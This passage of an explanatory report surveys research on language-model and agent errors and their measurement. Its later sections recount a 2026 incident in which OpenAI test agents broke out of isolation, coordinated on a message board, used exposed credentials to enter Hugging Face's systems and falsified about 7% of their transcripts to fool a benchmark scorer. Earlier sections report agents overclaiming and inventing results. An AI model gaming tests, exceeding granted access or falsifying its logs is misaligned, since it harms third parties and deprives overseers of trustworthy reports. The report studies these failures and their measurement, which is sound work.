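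McCoy and colleagues' work is one of the few cases in which researchers derived a failure of language models from a theory and then checked it. Their prediction is modest, since it gives the direction of an effect and not a list of errors that someone could score for hits and false alarms. But it has held up for a kind of model that did not exist when they made it. They predicted the failure from knowledge of how the system came to be, much as Chapanis explained the pilots' errors after looking at the switches.

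### Errors that models share

Investigators could get more data on machine errors by testing many models, as the flight deck researchers questioned many pilots, but this works less well if the models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

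| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

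Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because people will also choose a tempting wrong answer more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues did not give their questions to a human comparison group. Geirhos and colleagues' tests of classifiers are better evidence because people labelled the same pictures, and those people agreed with one another less than the classifiers did. Kim and colleagues also cite a study of creative tasks, by Wenger and Kenett, in which models' responses resembled each other far more than people's did.

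Shared errors can also corrupt the record of models' errors. Many researchers have one model grade another's answers, and a grader that makes the same error will mark it as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity to study this. Unlike error consistency, which counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ, it counts only matching answers as agreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

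All nine models used as graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). An error log compiled by a model similar to the one being graded would therefore tend to omit the errors that both make, and readers could not tell from the log that those errors were missing.

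Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted about 2%, so pairwise correlations understate how often all the models fail together. But 17 problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

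A vote among models can't correct an error that most of them make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the models' majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

### How much 46 runs are worth

The loss of information can be put in numbers. If N answers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

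effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives an example in which eight attempts at a problem, with a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to 2.6 independent attempts. More attempts soon stop helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

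Suppose an investigator gives one task to 46 operators and uses the share who fail to estimate how often tasks of that kind go wrong. The kappas from the picture experiment can be used as the correlations between operators' errors, since the two measures are nearly equal when accuracies are similar. The 46 operators then count as about 2.9 independent observations if we use the kappa for people, 0.33, and about 1.4 if we use the kappa for ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, 0.71.

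People do not err independently either, but on these figures they supply about twice as much information as models do. The pilots in the flight deck survey probably supplied much more, because each reported on years of different flights. An investigator with only a few models would learn more by adding tasks than by adding runs.

Repeated runs of a single model still differ somewhat. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a case in which taking a majority vote over one model's repeated answers raised its accuracy on mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, which would be impossible if every run made the same errors. By contrast, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that in one test, two models were right only 18% of the time but gave their most frequent answer about 93% of the time over five runs.

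Both results make sense if an error has a random part and a fixed part. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures the two parts separately in models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. Once the researchers had subtracted a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors in its separate answers were almost uncorrelated, so averaging the answers removes them. But the average errors, or biases, of two different models had a correlation of about 0.65 on the more robust measures. If the biases had been independent, combining 15 models would have made the bias almost four times smaller, but in the main comparison it did not shrink at all.

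### Slips, lapses and mistakes in the laboratory

The rule-based mistake has the best support of the categories of human error. The solver who coloured the rightmost shape red had found a rule that worked twice and applied it where it did not fit, and models made the same kind of mistake. Many models also show content effects, though these are small in some of the better ones.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on slips and lapses. It tested 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on text versions of 13 classic psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data.

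| Task | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a colour and ignore a conflicting word (Stroop) | Correct answers | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Say whether a letter matches the one two places back | False alarms on ordinary letters | 7% | 33% |
| Repeat nine digits in order | Correct sequences | 33% | 75% |
| Repeat three digits backwards | Correct sequences | 96% | 61% |

The Stroop errors look like slips. Models answered with the conflicting word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people, as if reading it out of habit. But the nine largest models were not reliably worse than people, so this may be a weakness of small models. The false alarms on letters, by contrast, persisted in the larger models.

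Of the human error types, lapses, or failures of memory, matched the models' errors least. People struggle to repeat nine digits because they forget some of them. The models had the digits in their input throughout, and most did well until they had to reverse the order, which people find easy with only three digits. These errors can't be forgetting, and an analyst who expected the models to fail where human memory is weakest would have picked the wrong task. There is also little support for explaining model errors by limited attention, as human errors are explained. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) gives preliminary evidence that models mostly fail to reproduce the way mental load changes people's biases.

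Hou and colleagues found that models' stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did, even though the probabilities the models gave to their answers did so about as well as people's reports. In another task, 37 of the 54 models placed the same bet on every answer, including one that always bet low despite being right 87% of the time. Questioning these models as Harris and colleagues questioned pilots would therefore produce a much poorer record.

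No people took the text versions of the tasks, so some of the differences may come from the changes in format. The models also gave only one answer at each step, at a setting that removes most of the randomness.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to an agent that works alone for hours. The material in these tasks was short enough to stay in the context window, so the models could not lose an instruction as an agent can in a long session. The tasks also did not test for violations, since none gave a model both a rule and a reason to break it.

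A wrong answer to one laboratory puzzle also has no effect on the next, but an agent that deletes the wrong folder may notice and restore it or build the rest of its work on the mistake. Its actions can also differ between runs of the same task, which an experimenter who records one answer to each puzzle cannot observe. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that all four models it tested varied their actions on identical inputs. Even the most consistent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions, and models were more often wrong on the tasks where they varied more.

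## Failure taxonomies built from logs of AI agents

An AI agent leaves a trace that is often dozens of steps long, rather than the single answer that ends a laboratory puzzle. Several research groups have now read large numbers of these traces and sorted the failures in them. They build their list of error modes from failures that have happened, whereas a SHERPA analyst starts from a fixed list.

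### Eight hundred attempts at research

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to agents doing scientific research. Its 100 tasks came from published work in seven fields. In a typical task, the agent was told what scientists already believed and what remained unexplained, but not what the original paper had concluded. It then had to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run computational experiments, analyse the results, write a paper and review it. Thirty tasks had a measurable target, such as a published record to beat, and the other 70 were open-ended.

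Eight agents, each a model paired with the software that runs it, attempted every task once. This produced 800 traces averaging 92 steps each.

The human experts began without a checklist. Each independently read complete runs, including the code, data files and final report, and wrote down any failure they noticed. Together they then grouped similar failures and split groups that mixed different ones, until further reading turned up nothing new (a point researchers call saturation). They identified 45 failure patterns.

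To test whether different people would apply the patterns in the same way, three experts separately labelled a sample of 50 traces, revised the categories where they disagreed, and tried again. In the fifth round they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85.

That figure comes at the end of a process designed to raise it. Fei and colleagues describe only one sample of 50, so by the fifth round the experts may have been relabelling runs they had already discussed. Three new annotators using the same definitions on new runs would probably agree less.

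It was too expensive to have experts label all 800 traces, so the researchers used an AI judge. The judge was an agent that could open the files and run code, so it could compare the claims in a report with what the run had produced. The researchers checked its labels against the experts' labels on the 50 traces, and did the same for a model that read the transcript once and had nothing else to go on.

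| Method | Kappa with experts, 45 patterns | Kappa with experts, 4 broad groups |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with access to the files | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Model that read only the transcript | 0.53 | 0.62 |

The gap is understandable because a report of an experiment that the code never ran looks normal until someone checks the code.

### What the judge counted

Fei and colleagues count each pattern at most once per run. The judge found 12,712 instances in the 800 runs, or about 16 patterns per run.

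| Group | Patterns | Share of all instances | Most frequent pattern, with share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that do not match the evidence | 12 | 31.0% | Conclusion that the method does not support (77.5%) |
| Shallow reasoning and failure to change course | 13 | 27.6% | Flaw found in self-review but not fixed (82.5%) |
| Shortcuts and misleading reports | 13 | 33.5% | Overclaiming and hiding negative results (78.1%) |
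| Engineering faults | 7 | 7.9% | Code errors and unstable calculations (25.8%) |

In one run, the agent had to test whether a simple model could forecast the energy use of heating and cooling systems as well as a neural network. The abstract of its paper reported that the simple model had beaten the network by 22.4%. But the network had barely learned anything, so beating it meant very little. The agent recognized this in the review at the end of the paper, where it called the headline finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network would have taken a one-line change, but the agent left both the network and the abstract as they were.

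Fei and colleagues use this run as an example of an agent acknowledging contrary evidence and then ignoring it in its conclusions. The run fits "flaw found in self-review but not fixed" at least as well, and the abstract could also count as overclaiming. A single decision not to change the network could therefore be counted as three failures.

The judge's instructions also raised the counts. The judge was told to list 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, or fewer if the run ended early, for example because of one fatal bug. A program rejected any analysis that listed too few, and the next attempt had to list at least five more. Under these rules almost every run will appear to have many faults, so the percentages can't show how many runs were sound.

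The validation figures are another reason for caution. If the judge's published accuracy, precision and recall pool all its yes-or-no decisions, the experts found about 11 patterns per run in the sample and the judge found about ten. The judge found 16 per run over the whole collection, and Fei and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Comparisons between agents are safer because the judge treated them all alike. The most common patterns were much the same for all eight agents, but the frequency of invented results varied. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs for each of the two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max.

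The experts agreed more easily on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the report, than on failures that require judging the agent's reasoning. Fei and colleagues therefore place less confidence in the 13 patterns of shallow reasoning, but they publish no separate kappa for them. Their most frequent pattern, in which the agent finds a flaw and does not fix it, is one of those 13.

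### Every failure or only the decisive one

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, an earlier taxonomy of failures in teams of AI agents. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), MAST has 14 failure modes, drawn from 200 traces and grouped by system design, coordination and verification. Fei and colleagues object that work of this kind labels what the agents said and which tools they called, so it misses failures that appear only in the files. MAST's stages are also stages of teamwork, so it has no category for an experiment that doesn't test its own hypothesis.

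In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected 170 failed runs to find which error made each one fail. The runs came from 11 settings, including customer service for a shop, incidents in cloud computing and open-ended web tasks. Annotators marked every point where an agent stopped making progress towards a correct outcome. They then identified the critical failure, the earliest one the agent did not recover from, and gave it one of nine labels.

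Three people separately labelled 30 of the runs. The kappas for each pair of labellers were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.89. These runs came from the same three settings the researchers had used to develop the categories. The researchers later applied the finished categories to 45 runs from other collections, which is a fairer test of whether the categories fit new material. The published kappas do not cover those runs.

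The mix of labels depended heavily on the setting. In the shop, the most common critical failure was that the user had not given enough information. This accounted for a third of the failed runs there, but none of the 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. In a fifth of the Magentic-One failures, a safety rule or a website's access restrictions had blocked the agent, which never happened in the shop. Unlike "misread the tool's output", neither label describes an error by the agent. The shop's figures would be a poor basis for predicting failures on the open web.

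*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write software and carry out tasks at a command line. For each failed run, the annotator worked backwards from the failed test, asking at each point which earlier step had produced the error, until they reached the earliest decision that had led to the failure. The annotator then chose one of six preset error types, such as edits in the wrong place or misread test results. Two annotators separately labelled a random 15% of the runs and reached a kappa of 0.73 on which step was decisive, but this figure does not measure their agreement on the type of error.

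| Study | Runs | What counts as one failure | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | 800, successful or not | Each of 45 patterns, at most once per run | 0.85 on 50 runs |
| Barke and colleagues | 170 failed | The earliest failure the agent did not recover from | 0.89 on 30 runs |
| Li and colleagues | 3,326, successful or not | The earliest decision that led to the failed test | 0.73 on 15% of runs, for the step |

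The kappas cannot be used to rank the three taxonomies because the annotators had different tasks: choosing one of nine labels for a run, finding one step among 40, or deciding whether each of 45 patterns is present.

The last two collections cannot supply failure rates either. Barke and colleagues left out successful runs, although for the shop they report that 39 of 115 attempts failed. Li and colleagues started with 7,936 runs and removed those that timed out, those with damaged records or faulty set-ups, and almost 2,000 successes of fewer than ten steps. These choices are sensible for studying failures in long runs, but removing short successes makes failure look more common, and removing runs that timed out probably makes it look less common.

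### One failed run under two taxonomies

The number of errors counted in a run can depend on the counting rule, even when everyone agrees about what happened. Madvil and colleagues describe a run from TRAIL, a public collection of 148 agent traces in which annotators marked 841 errors. The user wanted the airflow figures for two devices tested in a YouTube video. The agent never found the figures but answered "1325, 1250" anyway.

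TRAIL's annotators identified four issues in this run. Barke and colleagues did not label it, but their rules allow only one label.

| What happened | TRAIL | AGENTRX rules |
|---|---|---|
| The searches found nothing relevant | Poor retrieval | |
| The agent did not adapt after repeated errors | Resource abuse | |
| It called the scrolling tool with invalid arguments | Formatting error | |
| It made up the two figures | Hallucination | Invention of new information |
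| Failures counted | 4 | 1 |

The single label is correct only if the agent could still have recovered just before it made up the figures. Another analyst might think the run was lost when the scrolling tool stopped working, because the agent could no longer read the rest of the page, and label the failure "invalid invocation". That analyst would recommend repairing the tool calls, while the first would recommend blocking answers without a source.

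In the 44 Magentic-One runs, Barke and colleagues' annotators marked 295 failures but assigned 44 critical labels. Someone summarizing these traces could therefore report either number.

The ranking of failures can also change, because an error that is common but seldom makes a run fail will rank high among all errors but low among decisive ones. Invalid tool calls may be an example. They were the critical failure in only one of the 170 runs, but in one TRAIL trace the annotators marked the same kind of invalid call as a separate error at four successive steps.

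### When two labels describe one event

Madvil and colleagues also found overlapping categories in TRAIL. "Goal deviation" means that the system departs from the task, and "instruction non-compliance" means that it fails to perform the task and does something else. In one trace, a model was supposed to use a search agent but answered from its existing knowledge. TRAIL's annotators gave that step both labels, citing the same behaviour, but rated the error as high impact under one and medium impact under the other.

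The annotators were also inconsistent about the source of an error. In the trace with four invalid calls, they attributed the first two to the tool that received them and the last two to the model that wrote them. Someone using those labels to decide whether to fix the tool or the model would conclude that each caused half the errors.

Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which was testing its own evaluation product against TRAIL's labels, so they had an interest in finding fault with the labels. But they quote the definitions and the annotations, so readers can see the overlap themselves.

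Their results also support Fei and colleagues' finding that an AI judge's method matters a great deal. In one part of TRAIL, people had marked as errors only 29% of the steps that GPT-5.4 flagged when it read a whole trace at once. The figure was 82% when the same model examined the steps separately within the company's product. This score doesn't count errors the judge missed, so it doesn't show that the log was complete.

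*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label 1,821 agent runs of games, simulated household chores, shopping and travel planning. Each model could name up to three core failures per run, defined as failures that ruined the run or prevented a significant gain. A human expert settled any disagreement over these core failures.

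On the shopping task, the final labels contain an average of 4.22 core failures per run. Each of the two models listed at most three. Unless the expert added failures that neither model had listed as core, the two lists shared at most 1.78 failures on average, which is fewer than half of the final core failures.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether other models could name a failure when told where it was. GPT-4.1 chose the recorded failure mode 56% of the time and Qwen3-32B 45%. In a separate check, automatic verdicts on whether an agent had avoided an earlier failure were right 81.8% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.54.

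Each task, such as a text game or travel planning, has its own list of four to 15 failure modes. This probably makes the descriptions more precise, but it prevents anyone from adding the counts together across tasks.

Agreement can also vary within one taxonomy. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied groups of AI agents that play medical specialists and discuss a case. They derived ten failure modes from 720 logs, including giving too much weight to one specialist's authority. Two clinical experts then labelled 360 logs that were not used to develop the list. They found no failure outside the ten and reached an average kappa of 0.76. Labelling new logs is a better test of saturation than relabelling the original ones.

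In a second exercise, three medical experts checked 400 verdicts by an AI auditor, half of which had flagged a failure. Their agreement was lower, at 0.63 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters. By majority vote, they rejected 48 of the 200 flags (24%) and found six failures among the 200 cases the auditor had passed. The false flags matter because Zhu and colleagues used the same auditor to estimate failure rates across 14,400 cases.

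The most frequent failure Zhu and colleagues found, agents repeating their initial views, occurred in 98.42% of cases. A label that fits nearly every case can't distinguish good discussions from bad ones, and an agent that repeats a correct view may have done nothing wrong. Zhu and colleagues also count a failure once per case if it occurs at any point, which makes long discussions look worse. If a failure had a 10% chance of occurring in each round, it would affect 10% of one-round cases and 41% of five-round cases. They sensibly publish rates per check as well.

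### Failures that users did not flag

Companies often learn about failures from complaints. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how many failures this misses. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. The failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed.

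The researchers sorted the invisible failures into eight types. The three most common are the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly without explanation; the "silent mismatch", in which the system answers a different question from the one the user meant; and the "confidence trap", in which the user accepts a wrong answer that the system gave confidently.

Of the 100,000 conversations, 63% contained only one message from the user. A user who sends only one message has no chance to complain about the reply, so a failure in such a conversation is almost certain to be invisible. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. That is probably the better estimate of how often users stay silent when they have a chance to object. Even at that rate, a company relying on complaints would miss a large part of its failures.

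Potts and Sudhof measured agreement between two AI annotators, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and tried different ways of presenting the conversations.

| What the annotators read | Kappa: was there a failure, and was it visible? | Kappa: which type? |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| A summary of tags | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Three models tagged each conversation with details such as "user expresses frustration", and both annotators then read the same summary of the tags. Potts and Sudhof had the annotators work from the summary alone because this gave the highest agreement, 0.84. But two annotators who read the same summary can agree about a conversation that it misrepresents. Agreement fell to 0.62 when they could also see the conversation, perhaps because it contained details that the summary had left out. The 0.84 therefore measures how similarly the annotators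 interpreted the summaries, and the 0.62 is a better measure of their agreement about the conversations themselves.

The conversations come from old models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. To estimate which failures would persist, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the messages from 2,000 of the one-message conversations, and labelled the answers in the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to less than 10% with the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, and the mix of types was similar.

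The fall is large enough that some of it is surely real, but how much is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the annotator and one of the four models it judged, and Goel and colleagues found that AI graders favour models similar to themselves. Potts and Sudhof argue that their annotator can reliably detect failures in WildChat because it is much more capable than the models it is judging, but that argument doesn't apply when it judges equally capable models.

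The evidence that the types persist is weaker. The test used only one message per conversation, so nearly every failure had to be invisible, and types that develop over several exchanges had little or no chance to occur. The stable mix therefore applies to only a few of the eight types. The messages also date from 2023 and 2024, and people may now ask for harder things.

The tags changed more than the types did. Drifting off topic affected 3.7% of the original answers and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The share of answers that gave the user more than they asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. An analyst who assumed that a better model makes the same errors less often would have missed that increase.

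### From labels to causes

Researchers now have thousands of labelled traces from current AI agents. People can agree well on some of the labels, especially those they can check against a file or a failed test. But agreement on a label does not establish what caused the failure.

Besides labelling the failures, Fei and colleagues trace most of them to the lack of a "metacognitive loop" in which an agent checks its work, acts on what it finds and questions its approach. They attribute this lack to the models rather than the software around them, because the same patterns occurred in all eight agents.

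The study's design can't separate failures caused by the models from failures caused by their setup. Six of the models ran in Claude Code, the other two each ran in a different program, and no model ran in more than one. The agents also shared a set of instructions, which could have produced the same failure in all of them.

In the published instructions, the researchers told the agent to write its paper, reread it as a sceptical reviewer, and append a review naming the weakest point. They asked for a cautious conclusion if the evidence was weak, but they did not tell the agent to fix the flaw it had named. An agent that followed the instructions closely would find a serious problem, write it down and stop, and the judge would record "flaw found in self-review but not fixed". This was the most frequent failure in the study, and it may result partly from how the researchers set the task.

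The pattern is also hard to use as a measure of an agent's quality. An agent can show the pattern only after finding a flaw in its own work, so an agent that never noticed any would get a perfect score.

Fei and colleagues say that they did not test whether changes to the surrounding software could close the loop. They could add one sentence telling the agent to fix any serious flaw before it finishes, then repeat the 800 runs. If the rate fell from 82.5% to 20%, the instructions would have been a large part of the cause. If it barely changed, the case for a deficit in the models would be stronger. The three experts' kappa of 0.85 can't distinguish these explanations, because it would be the same in either case.

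Li and colleagues built a tool that locates the step where a run went wrong, gave its diagnosis to the agent and let the agent try again. They report that this consistently rescued failed runs without a larger budget. This is better evidence about what caused the failures than agreement between annotators, although any hint might help an agent on its second attempt. Giving some agents an equally detailed but wrong diagnosis would show how much the correct one contributes.

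## Incident investigations, databases and reporting duties

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the break-in was carried out by its own models, which it had been testing for their ability to hack. Investigators had to reconstruct the failure from surviving records because nobody had set it up as an experiment.

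OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed on August 26. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the second report with a staff member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so it could measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on isolation instead. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or one another, but they exchanged messages through a shared software service, got online, and used login credentials that other people had exposed to enter parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They also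 downloaded four private code repositories.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

### What the investigators could read

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited written reasoning. They could not question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

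The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts from nearly all the agents that had touched the board. To estimate what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. Because some transcripts had gaps, the collection covered only a little over 90% of what those agents did on the board.

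A trace is the best evidence of what an agent did only if the agent can't alter it, and these agents had falsified at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. Each of the 96 contains a step where the log shows one command but the machine ran another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but could not rule out subtler ones.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far too many for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It was also one of the two models under investigation. One of these AI readers overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's disguised attempt to insert malicious code without making clear that the code was malicious. Goel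 and colleagues found that AI graders favour similar models, which is a reason to take this seriously, and METR says it can't rule out that the model lied.

OpenAI also limited what the investigation covered. It set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed the investigators to print only 30 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's own report for containing almost no verbatim reasoning.

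Even careful accounts of the same event can differ. METR writes that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while OpenAI writes that an agent found 14. Both numbers may be correct if METR and OpenAI counted different things.

### What the agents were after

In July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to pass the test. But METR read the transcripts and found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out a way to produce the correct answer to any task. They had also read the paper describing the benchmark, and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the answer and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

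OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

The evidence for this motive is fairly good because the agents' actions fit their written reasoning. They kept going after they had the answers, which makes little sense if answers were their only goal. METR also found that, before the attack began, many of them were working on ways to tamper with the test's records and scoring.

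The motive does not explain why the agents were willing to do it. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness, and METR thinks these impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. Training may also have contributed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, an investigation that could take weeks or months. The root cause of the best-documented incident of 2026 has therefore not been established.

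### Seven hundred out of how many?

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched in the tests | Tens of thousands; OpenAI withheld the exact number | 3.5% if there were 20,000; under 1% if there were 80,000 |
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
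| Agents already established on the board when the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |

The first figure is closest to the chance that an agent in such a test would end up attacking another company, while the last is closer to the chance that an agent would join an attack its peers had started. A news report could accurately cite either figure.

None of these percentages comes from independent trials, because most of the agents were copies of one model and they read and answered one another's messages. An agent that had never seen the board might not have behaved this way. The 700 agents are therefore closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often such attacks happen.

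Anthropic's search of its own records shows another difficulty with denominators. After the Hugging Face disclosure, the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Claude could reach the internet only because someone had misconfigured the test environment, so runs in properly sealed environments could not produce this error. The relevant rate should therefore be calculated only from runs in misconfigured environments, and it could be far higher.

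### Predictions the breach seems to confirm

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a list of warning signs for loss of control, including unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation, deception, manipulation and self-preserving behaviour. On August 6, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) matched the breach to the first two.

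Unauthorised resource acquisition clearly fits, since the agents used credentials and computers that nobody had given them. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to judge. The term usually means that a system learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but not in other settings. IST's evidence was that the model was "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark, but an agent that uses forbidden means to solve its assigned task still has the intended goal. Three weeks later METR reported that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer, which fits the label better. If analysts can apply a label under both accounts, its use is little evidence of which account is correct.

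IST also placed the breach at Level 2 of its warning scale. One criterion for that level is that an incident has moved from a test environment to production. OpenAI was still testing the agents, but Hugging Face's systems were in production. IST counted this as deployment, but another reader could reasonably disagree.

Analysts can stretch older predictions further, such as the prediction that MILTON might withhold its plans. OpenAI's agents made their plans on a message board whose importance the company's incident managers had not recognised. To call this a match, an analyst has to ignore the traffic, the AGI and the control room, and keep only the idea of a system whose operators don't know its plans.

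Carlucci and colleagues predicted more specifically that a shutdown would come late. Something close to this happened at OpenAI, where staff saw alerts in June and let the tests continue. But the prediction and the breach both date from 2026, so anyone scoring the prediction would have to confirm which came first.

The wording of a prediction determines how much a match is worth:

| Prediction | Does the breach match? | What would have counted against it |
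|---|---|---|
| An AI agent will exceed its authority | Yes | Almost nothing, given how many agents are in use |
| Agents under test will try to cheat | Yes | Agents reporting that their tasks were impossible |
| Agents will break into a company to steal test answers | Yes on the July account, mostly no on METR's | Agents that already had the answers |
| Agents kept apart will find one another and organise to fool a scorer | Yes | Agents working alone |

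Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five mistaken beliefs she held when she joined METR's investigation. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and that their goal was to get the answer keys. Her expectations were specific enough to be proved wrong, whereas the label "loss of control" would have fitted both the incident she expected and the one she found.

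A fair score would also include predictions that did not come true. Self-preservation appears on IST's list and among MILTON's risks, but METR found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. Someone could defend the prediction by saying that the agents were preserving the group, but then "self-preservation" would cover both an agent that protects itself and one that sacrifices itself.

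The same problem affects other comparisons. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) checks AI incidents against the risks that companies disclosed to American investors. It counts an incident as covered if the filing named that type of risk, even if it described nothing like the incident. Fewer incidents would have been covered if the filing had to describe something similar.

### How news becomes a database entry

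Few incidents get an investigation like METR's. Most public records of AI failures come from the press. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news stories, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which groups reports about the same event into one incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives the database's size in October 2025 as 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is more automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident if AI contributed to actual harm, or a hazard if it plausibly could. If the individual articles receive different labels, the monitor uses the most common one. Another model writes the summary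 and fills in the type of harm from three of the articles. The same page gives the monitor's output as about ten entries a day in one place and 30 in another.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so it is likely to record later coverage as a separate event. METR published its findings 41 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so a system built this way could easily record the breach as two events and list the wrong motive for the first.

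An entry need not involve a failure. OECD's *Deployment of AI-Enabled Autonomous Combat Drones Raises Future Risks* records that a manufacturer presented new uncrewed aircraft at a conference in Rome. Nobody had been hurt, and the monitor correctly labelled the event a hazard, but the entry still lists injury and death as the harm types. The model classed one of the entry's 18 articles as neither an incident nor a hazard because the article only reported on the aircraft's development. Salmon and colleagues analysed an imagined aircraft of roughly this kind, but the entry can't help anyone check their predictions because it describes no errors.

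### What a count leaves out

The number of recorded incidents depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

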